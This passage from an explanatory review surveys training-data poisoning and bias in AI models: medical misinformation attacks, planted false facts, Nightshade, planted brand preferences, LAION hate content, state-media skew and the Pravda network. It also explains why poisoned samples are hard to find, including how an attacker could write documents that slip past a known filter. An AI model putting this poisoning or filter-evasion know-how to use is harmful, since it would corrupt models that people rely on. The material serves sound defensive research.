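The researchers' explanation is that language contains many rare patterns, which a model learns slowly. When training stops, the model has learned the common patterns but not all of the rare ones. Longer training teaches it more of them but also gives the poison more time to act. If training stops at about the point where these two effects balance, the exponent is

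a = 2β / (β + γ)

where β describes how quickly the unlearned part of the clean data shrinks, and γ how quickly the poison's influence grows. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, for instance, a is 1.2. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 250, compared with 10,000 under the square rule. Low poison rates would do more harm than the smooth theory suggests.

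The link to real language models is still a hypothesis, as Halder and colleagues acknowledge. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters show the slow-learning directions that the theory needs. But over a narrow range of poison rates, a sum of one term in ε and another in ε² can also look like a power between 1 and 2, so the exponent alone doesn't show that the theory applies. Perplexity is also an average over all the test text, so it can't show whether a 1% rise affects every subject equally or comes from a large loss in one of them.

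### Planted medical misinformation

Planted falsehoods about one real subject have been studied most in medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues added fake medical articles to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write articles that contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down the risks of a procedure. Producing 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost them less than $100.

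They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 31 billion tokens of text. The poisoned articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery or medications, and made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. The team later used much smaller shares, and also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. They trained all of these models themselves, although a summary by NYU Langone, where members of the team work, gives the impression that they attacked GPT-4 and Llama 2.

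To measure the harm, the team gave each model a few opening words about a medical term, such as its treatment or risks. Reviewers then read the continuations without knowing which model had written them. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models wrote more harmful text about both the targeted topics and medical topics that the fake articles didn't cover.

The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that significantly increased harmful answers in the larger model was 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts this at 2,000 articles, which would have cost about $4 at the team's price. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, a figure that *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also reports. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poison rate. The 4.8% is an increase over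 a clean model, while the 7% is a share of all answers, and clean models of this size also make medical mistakes.

The attack was a simulation, so these figures don't reflect how hard it would be to get 2,000 articles into a training set. Most mentions of medical terms in the Pile come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research where an outsider can't simply post a page, but a substantial share comes from Common Crawl. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but a visitor wouldn't see it.

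### Why the medical exams missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. Alber and colleagues used two general language tests and several medical ones, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of medical licensing exams.

Averaging can explain part of this result. If 25 of those questions concerned a poisoned topic and accuracy on them fell by 20 points, the model would get five more questions wrong and its total score would fall by 0.4 points. The test format also matters, because an exam question lists a few answers and the model only has to rate the correct one as most probable. The reviewers read free text, which can contain false claims that no exam question covers.

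Small models' scores on a hard exam also have little room to fall, because the models may already be guessing many of the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found a similar result with GPT-4o, a much more capable model. After fine-tuning on poisoned medical data, GPT-4o scored close to clean versions on MedQA and two other medical tests. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

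Alber and colleagues tried three simple remedies on poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied a relevant research abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the instruction and the abstracts might work better on a commercial chatbot.

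A separate program that checked the models' answers did better. It used GPT-4 to break each passage into simple claims, such as "aspirin may treat headache", and looked for them in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. The program caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but only 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless passages, so a hospital using it would have to review or discard many good answers.

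### Passing a direct question

Tian and Rizoiu found that asking a model directly about a suspected falsehood is a poor guide to how the model uses the fact. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

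The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

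The models still played worse. The accuracy of Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and choosing the false capital more often accounted for only 10.3 points of that loss. A tester who counted only the planted answer would therefore miss more than half of the loss. In most of the additional errors, the rule picked a third city. This can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the city that fits best overall may be neither.

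A model could answer a direct question correctly and still choose the false capital on a board. In tests with 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model switched from the true to the false capital on 63 boards, but on 26 of them it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. The false statements had weakened that direct preference without reversing it.

Later training on true statements sometimes corrected the model's answers but not the decisions that depended on them. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones and later trained the model on the truth. The corrected model ranked the true capital higher in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a city at random. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside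 the true ones, the corrected model scored 82.7%. False claims on the web usually appear alongside true ones, so this milder result is probably the better guide to the effect of scraped data.

The researchers also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 with lighting fires on purpose. The team trained models on the false posts, corrected posts or unrelated text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires.

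Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. In another test, when the team combined the correct number, 24, with the false wording about arrests, the models repeated the arrest claim in 58% of their answers. When the passages kept the accurate wording about charges but used the number 183, the models never claimed there had been arson arrests. The experiment covers only one news story, and the posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, which is a high dose. But it suggests that a check for a false claim has to look for its meaning as well as its exact details.

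### One word in an image generator

*Nightshade* (2023) presents an attack on individual prompts in models that generate images from text, so the damage can be limited to a single word. For example, an attacker alters pictures of dogs so that a person still sees a dog but a model detects the features of a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws something like a cat when a user asks for a dog. The alteration resembles the clean-label attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe.

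The attack works because a training set may have billions of images, but only a small fraction of them have captions that mention a particular animal or art style. The researchers needed fewer than 100 poisoned images to corrupt the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. The damage also spread to related words, such as from "dog" to "puppy".

Unlike most poisoning research, *Nightshade* was partly meant for practical use. Its creators worked with artists who objected to companies training on their pictures without permission. The creators hoped the threat of poisoned images would encourage companies to pay for licences.

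In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's alterations. Because Nightshade is free to download, anyone can use it to make altered pictures and train a detector on them. A company can also keep using images it collected before Nightshade came out. The attack may still work if a developer does neither, or if artists adopt a new method that existing detectors don't recognise.

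### Wrong labels in the tests themselves

Scoring each class separately works only if the test labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used a program to find suspicious labels, then asked people to check them. On average, they estimated that at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong. The figure was at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition.

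Errors in test labels can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose 6% of the pictures labelled "maple" in a test are really oaks. A model that identifies every tree correctly scores 94% on that class, whereas a model that has learned the same mistake from its training data can score higher. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels could change which model scored best. Larger models sometimes did better than smaller ones on the original labels but worse on the corrected ones, apparently because they had learned the datasets' systematic labelling errors more thoroughly.

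The ten datasets are now old, and developers of current models rely on other tests. An average error rate, like an average accuracy score, doesn't show how errors are distributed across classes. If 3.3% of labels are wrong overall, most classes could be almost free of errors while two similar classes are badly mixed up.

### Errors from machine-generated text

A language model wrote the fake medical articles, and language models also write a growing share of ordinary web text. Most of that text isn't intended to change any model, but its mistakes can still enter training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written. Quality declined from one model to the next, and rare material disappeared first. Accuracy on a subject that few people write about could therefore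 fall before an overall score changed much.

In a reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the generated data to what was already there. In a simple linear model, if the first round has error E, the error after n rounds is

replacing: n × E

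adding: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

Replacing the data makes the error ten times as large after ten rounds, but adding to it never makes the error more than about 1.64 times as large. Adding data limits the error because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing total. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

The reply gives good reason to doubt that generated text will ruin models in general, since the web pages in existing archives won't disappear. That reason is weaker for a new drug or a recent event, because a developer may have little original text about it to keep. The calculation also depends on the errors in each round being random. If many chatbots repeat the same wrong dose and websites copy it, the errors match, and adding more of that text makes the wrong answer more common.

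## Systematic bias: errors that lean one way

Systematic bias is a tendency for a model's errors or preferences to lean in the same direction. Averaging removes random errors but not a lean. Suppose a model guesses people's ages from photographs, and its error on person i is

eᵢ = b + uᵢ

where b is the same for everyone and uᵢ is a random part that averages zero. Over n people, the average error is b plus a random remainder of about σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of uᵢ. If b is 3 years and σ is 6 years, the remainder shrinks to 0.6 years over 100 people, but the 3 years stay.

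Some builders of large datasets have relied on averaging to deal with bad captions. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) criticises the belief that correct captions elsewhere in a dataset make up for wrong ones. That belief is wrong whenever b isn't zero.

### Three senses of bias

In the statistical sense, a model is biased if b isn't zero. This definition requires a right answer to compare the model's output with, such as a person's true age.

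Bias can also mean unequal treatment of social groups. A model might guess 3 years too high for women and 3 years too low for men. If the test has equal numbers of both, b is zero overall, so the model has no statistical bias even though it treats the groups differently.

A model may favour a viewpoint or a brand without making an error, because a question like whether Boeing is better than Airbus has no agreed correct answer. A researcher has to choose a baseline, such as an even split or a model trained without the suspect text, and whether the model counts as biased can depend on that choice.

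Each kind of bias can come from wrong labels, genuine but skewed content, or planted content. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Kind of bias | Wrong labels | Genuine but skewed content | Planted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical error in guessing ages | A website's faulty date makes everyone in its photographs three years too young | Most photographs show film actors who look young for their age, so the model guesses too high for other people | Someone uploads photographs of children with adult ages to defeat an age check |
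| Unequal treatment | Annotators mark harmless posts in one dialect as abusive | Most news photographs of one group accompany crime stories | Activists caption pictures of a minority "criminal" |
| Lean towards a viewpoint or brand | Text extraction drops the word "advertisement", so a sales pitch reads like a review | The law lets only one side of a dispute publish | A company posts comments praising its own product |

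Birhane and colleagues cite a real case similar to the dialect example. Researchers found systematic racial bias in every hate-speech dataset they examined, and classifiers trained on that data marked tweets in African-American English as abusive at a substantially higher rate.

### A planted preference between brands

To measure a planted bias, Graf and colleagues trained a matching clean model for each poisoned one. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the first company for reasons such as safety, comfort or cost. They planted 40 of each set in the pretraining data and kept the other 20 for testing.

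A model's score is the share of test questions q for which

log p(answer favouring the attacker's company | q) > log p(same answer with the names swapped | q)

A model with no overall preference would score about 50%. The clean models scored between 52% and 55% before fine-tuning, so they already leaned slightly towards the attacker's companies. The score records only which answer is more probable, so a 51-to-49 preference counts the same as a 99-to-1 preference. It doesn't show how often the model would recommend Boeing in conversation.

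The team pretrained models of five sizes with planted text making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points each poisoned model scored above its clean counterpart, before and after fine-tuning. The figure in brackets is the retention, which is the shift after fine-tuning divided by the shift before it.

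| Model size (parameters) | 0.1% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.001% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) |

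Before fine-tuning, the planted preference carried over to questions that weren't in the training data, so the models had learned something more general than 40 fixed answers. The effect also levelled off. Raising the share of planted text from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points in the largest model.

Graf and colleagues say retention falls from about 40% to under 15% as models grow. This holds at the highest poison rate, but at a rate of 0.001% the largest model kept 21%. These percentages are imprecise because a remaining shift of 2.6 points is only one or two answers out of 60.

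The layout of the planted texts also affected how much of the bias survived fine-tuning. The results in the table come from texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The team also tried a question-and-answer layout and plain text with no labels. At the 0.1% rate, all three shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 2.2 points of the shift remained with the question-and-answer layout and none with the plain text, which was the hardest of the three to filter out.

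Forty texts of about 50 tokens total only 2,000 tokens. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so reaching a rate of 0.1% would have meant repeating each text about 26,000 times. Identical comments under different articles can get through deduplication that compares whole documents, but an attacker would need about a million of them in the finished dataset. Only about 4% of posted comments end up there, so the attacker would have to post some 26 million. The lowest rate would take about 260,000 posts, which an automated campaign could manage, and that rate still moved the largest model by 11 points before fine-tuning.

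### Hateful captions and stereotypes in LAION

Scraped data can also be biased without an attacker. Birhane and colleagues compared hateful text in two sets of captioned web images, LAION-400M and the later LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion English captions. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and scored them with pysentimiento, an open-source program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language.

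At a threshold of 0.5, the program flagged 0.298% of the captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger LAION-2B-en, a rise of about 15%. The paper's headline figure of nearly 12% is more cautious because it compares the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the range for the larger. The researchers estimate about 1.2 million flagged captions in LAION-400M and about 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

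Birhane and colleagues concluded that scale makes hateful content worse, but the datasets also differed in how they were filtered. LAION's makers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to discard poor matches, and they lowered the required score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. The researchers mention this as a possible cause, and add that the larger scrape may have included worse parts of Common Crawl.

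The detector also counts a broad range of text as hateful. One of the paper's examples is a political headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would benefit illegal immigrants, which the detector rated hateful with a score of 0.902. Many readers would be more likely to call that headline partisan or misleading than hate speech.

LAION's safety filter checked only the images. In LAION-2B-en, the text classifier pysentimiento labeled the captions of 0.24% of the images rated safe as probably hateful, compared with about 6% of those rated unsafe. Some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive images, so Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering both images and captions.

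Because an audit of captions doesn't show what a model learns from them, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) took models with the same architecture, one trained on each dataset, and tested them on photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues report in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) that later work in this line found that larger datasets can make models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. Another team found stronger gender and racial skew after training on the larger LAION dataset. A researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the full collection, which led to its takedown in December 2023, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts.

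Girrbach and colleagues extended the audit from samples to all of LAION-400M that they could still download. Their programs found almost 200 million people large enough to classify and labelled each one's perceived gender and ethnicity. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. They then collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share there with its usual share:

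Δ = (share among images with crime words / share in the whole dataset) − 1

Δ was +57% for men, +51% for people who looked Black and +206% for people who looked Middle Eastern, whose share had tripled. It was −22% for people who looked White and for those who looked East Asian. The ethnicity labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the program. A picture with a crime word in its caption may also show a victim or a judge rather than a suspect, but a model that matches pictures with text learns the association either way.

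The team went on to measure how much of a model's gender bias one could predict from the data. For each of more than two thousand social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M linked the same word with women:

d = (average match with pictures of women − average match with pictures of men) / standard deviation

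A straight line through these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories in one CLIP model, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as the data predicting 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. The figure measures how closely the models follow the data's pattern from one word to the next. It doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still score 100%, because its points would lie exactly on a straight line. Results for ethnicity were inconclusive, because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who didn't look White.

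### Political lean

Text datasets also lean politically. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents sampled from six open datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral. In Dolma 3, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77. The ratio was 2.55 in the Pile and 6.28 in a set of sample answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifiers recognised 59% of left-leaning documents and 75% of right-leaning ones.

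The researchers also asked models trained on these datasets to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements taken from European voting guides. Across eight policy areas, including migration, welfare and the environment, the models' positions correlated with those in their training data at an average of 0.88.

This is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because the positions in the four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their result doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. The cause is also hard to identify in comparisons between countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models' views of political figures vary with the language and region they come from, but a company's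 location influences its moderation rules as well as its choice of data.

### State media in training data

Governments produce a lot of free, well-written text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large open training datasets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for articles by state media (outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences). They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used a public database to separate outlets with independent editors, such as the BBC, from government-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

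In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose steeply after 2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. Many did so to stop AI companies from using their work for free, and each had a right to, but together they left governments' own outlets with a larger share of the state-media pages that crawlers could still collect.

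Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. In 2025, the database reclassified the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, the United States has more "controlled" English pages in the collection than Russia, about 9.2 million against 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the overall rise is from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on the reclassification.

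State media supply a much larger share of the text in languages with little else online. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Controlled outlets make up 58.5% of the Uyghur share, or roughly a tenth of all Uyghur text in the dataset. A high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda, since state media also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from independent broadcasters.

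These outlets can be biased even when their dates and numbers are correct. In the English-language articles that Li and colleagues examined, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The Russian side also published far more in English, with 215,984 articles to Ukraine's 4,066. A model trained only on these articles would be exposed to the Russian wording much more often.

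There is still little direct evidence that such text changes a trained model. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that models became more favourable to the Chinese government after further training on Chinese state-coordinated media. Li and colleagues' own test didn't alter any weights. They used retrieval to supply four models with state-media articles, and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The articles moved answers towards the claims of the country that published them, most strongly when they came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in two. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in 7 of 8 set-ups, as expected, since the answers were scored against Wikipedia.

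### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, appears to be designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned of this in February 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

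The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33.55% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which points to live search, but much of the coverage described this as poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) does so in its headline and quotes NewsGuard's wording below it.

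*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes the scale of the problem and its cause. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each from two countries to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

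All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that hardly anyone else had covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked stories produced none. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

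The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%, though the second audit is too small to establish the true rate. Its 416 answers came from repeating 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard.

The argument about cause is less convincing. The researchers reason that successful grooming would make Pravda sites turn up in answers to all sorts of questions, but a propagandist has good reason to plant stories on topics nobody else has written about. The same 34 citations could also come from a deliberate campaign that exploits these data voids. Lawfare also treats data voids and deliberate grooming as problems that both occur.

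Neither audit shows that the network changed a trained model. When a chatbot cites a Pravda site, it probably found the page through live search, as with the rabies story that a Reddit group planted. To test for an effect on the weights, a researcher would have to switch search off and repeat the questions, ideally comparing models trained with and without the network's pages. Both audits also tested chatbots from early 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

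### Whether an honest skew is an integrity failure

Planted comments praising Boeing fail the test of integrity because their collector mistakes them for genuine ones. It is harder to say whether a dataset fails when every item is genuine but the whole is skewed in one direction.

People who say skewed data can still have integrity can argue that integrity belongs to individual samples. A photograph of a male engineer captioned "engineer" is correct, and so are a million more like it. On this view, the collection is unrepresentative, but its integrity is intact because nothing in it is false or altered. They can also argue that there is no agreed standard of balance to restore. Ceron and colleagues make this point about politics. They consider true neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion an equal chance would include defences of Nazism, and they want developers to document the lean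 instead of correcting it.

The opposing argument is based on how developers use the data. Someone who trains a model on Russian-language web pages treats them, at least roughly, as a sample of what Russian speakers think and write. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model meant to represent languages more equally, argues that on some subjects the collection as a whole is not such a sample. Russian law effectively makes it a crime to disagree in public with the state's position on LGBT rights, so the pages that remain reflect "legal suppression of the alternatives" and are little evidence of public opinion. The model's developers therefore applied extra filtering to Russian-language text.

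Even if the two sides agreed on every fact about the Russian web, they could still disagree about whether the definition covers a dataset as a whole or only its individual items. The narrower reading works better. Every large dataset departs from somebody's expectations, and a developer who scrapes billions of pages rarely has a definite belief about their proportions, so almost any dataset would fail on the wider reading. The wider reading also gives a developer nothing to repair. The affected samples, S_m, are items in the training set, but the fault in a censored web is the absence of articles that people were afraid to write, and deleting the state's articles doesn't supply the missing ones.

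Suppose a Russian news agency publishes a slanted but accurate article for human readers, and a Pravda site reprints it word for word to influence chatbots. Under the narrow reading, only the reprint is a manipulated sample, even though a model learns the same thing from both. If the article contains a false statement, both copies are at least incorrect samples, and a developer has reason to remove them regardless of who wrote them or why.

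A skew in representation can be harmful even when the captions are accurate, as when an image generator never draws women as engineers. Identifying the problem as one of representation does affect the choice of remedy, because filters that remove unwanted content can create a new skew. Birhane and colleagues want hateful text removed from training data, but they warn that filters without careful attention to context can "censor and erase marginalized languages, identities, and experiences".

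Suppose a group writes 5% of the text in a dataset, and a filter wrongly removes 40% of the group's text but only 5% of everyone else's. The group's share of the remaining text falls to 3.2%. A hate-speech detector that misjudges African-American English would have this kind of effect, removing text by some of the people it was meant to protect. A filter that dropped every Russian page about LGBT rights would also remove the few that critics had managed to publish. Dropping every Uyghur page from controlled outlets would shrink an already small supply of text by about a tenth.

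Birhane and colleagues suggest that dataset makers publish the raw scores from several detectors, describe what each threshold would remove, and let users decide. The developer of a picture generator for children's stories could then filter more strictly than someone building a tool for stock photographs. If the missing text exists elsewhere, a developer can also add it or give it more weight, for example by licensing articles from the independent broadcasters that now block crawlers.

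## Why finding all the affected samples is so hard

Developers have to find bad training data before they can remove it, but people can read only a tiny part of a web-scale dataset. Programs can read all of it, but they make mistakes, and even a small error rate is a problem when the affected samples are very rare.

### Checking a random part of the data

The simplest method is to pick samples at random and have people check them. Suppose the checkers never make a mistake. If a dataset has N samples, m of them affected, and the checkers read n, they will find on average

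n × m / N

affected samples. The identified fraction α, meaning the share of the affected samples that the developer has found, is therefore about n / N. Checking a tenth of the data finds about a tenth of the bad samples, however many there are.

If 500 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, checking a random 5,000 finds about 50 of them and leaves 450. The check is still useful for estimating that about 1% of all the labels are wrong, give or take 0.3 percentage points, but it doesn't show which of the other 45,000 images to remove.

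When the bad samples are much rarer, a developer may not even learn that they exist. The largest training set that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens, and 250 bad documents were enough for a backdoor. Checking a million of the 260 million would find about one. The probability of finding none is

(1 − 1/260)²⁵⁰ ≈ 38%

At a minute per document, the check would take one person about eight years of full-time work. If it found nothing, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three documents in a million were bad. The whole corpus could still contain up to about 780 bad documents, three times as many as the backdoor needed. To have a 50% chance of finding all 250, the checkers would have to read 99.7% of the corpus.

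Finding one bad sample can lead to others, but only if they have something in common that a program can search for. For example, if a checker notices a document with an odd string of characters, a program can search the whole corpus for that string and may find the other 249.

### Filters and rare targets

A filter examines every sample and flags the suspicious ones. Its recall is the share of affected samples that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a filter would do the following on the same corpus:

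| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | 247 or 248 | 2 or 3 |
| About 260 million clean documents | about 260,000 | about 259.7 million |

Only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. That rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the flags here to be right. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for documents that a chatbot looks up while answering.

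The developer could delete all 260,000 flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, a small loss if the mistakes fall evenly across subjects and groups of writers. But real filters can make far more mistakes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to look for suspicious themes in a clean set of short questions and answers, and it wrongly flagged 7.8% of them. At that rate, a developer would lose about 20 million of the 260 million documents.

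### Does recall have to be near perfect?

In *AI Integrity*, a report on defending AI systems against backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that even very accurate filters would let through enough poisoned data to create a backdoor. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned tokens. If a backdoor needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens, an attacker would have to plant 287 million for enough to survive, which is still only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need to plant only about 29 million.

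The same arithmetic also supports a more hopeful view, because the attacker doesn't pay for the rest of the corpus. What matters to the attacker is how many documents to plant. For 250 to get past a filter with recall r, the number is

250 / (1 − r)

which is 25,000 at 99% recall and 250,000 at 99.9%. Even a filter that catches only half of the poison doubles the work. According to the figures from Graf and colleagues, about 4% of posted comments reach a finished training set. Adding a filter with 99% recall would raise the number of comments an attacker has to post from about 6,300 to 630,000.

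A larger attack is also easier to notice. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents, the filter flags 24,750 of them along with the 260,000 clean ones, so about one flagged document in twelve is poisoned. A developer who read a hundred flagged documents would probably see eight or nine poisoned ones, and could then search for more like them.

This reply assumes that the 99% recall applies to the documents the attacker plants. Researchers measure recall on attacks they know about, but an attacker with a copy of the filter can write many documents, throw away the ones it flags and plant the rest. The filter then catches none of the planted documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that developers keep their filters secret. Honest mistakes aren't selected to evade the filter, so partial recall is more dependable against incorrect samples than against manipulated ones.

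### Outliers inside a model

A filter needs some sign that a sample is affected. Two methods from research on image classifiers look for samples that a trained model processes in an unusual way. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) explains and tests both.

The first, called spectral signatures, starts by training a model on the suspect data. A program records the list of numbers with which the model represents each sample, and finds the direction v in which these lists vary most. Each sample then gets a score:

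sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

Here aᵢ is the representation of sample i and ā is the average over all samples. The developer removes the samples with the highest scores and trains again.

The method works when the poison causes most of the variation. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned and their average representation lies a distance d from the clean average, the poisoned samples add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. If ε is 5% and d is 10, the poison adds 4.75, so the direction stands out clearly. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the same distance adds only about 0.0001, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The poisoned documents would have to be about a hundred times further from the clean average to add 1.

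A developer could improve the odds by first sorting the documents into small groups of similar ones. If all 250 poisoned documents were in a group of 10,000, ε would be 2.5% in that group. But an attacker can spread them over many subjects and styles, as Hu and colleagues did.

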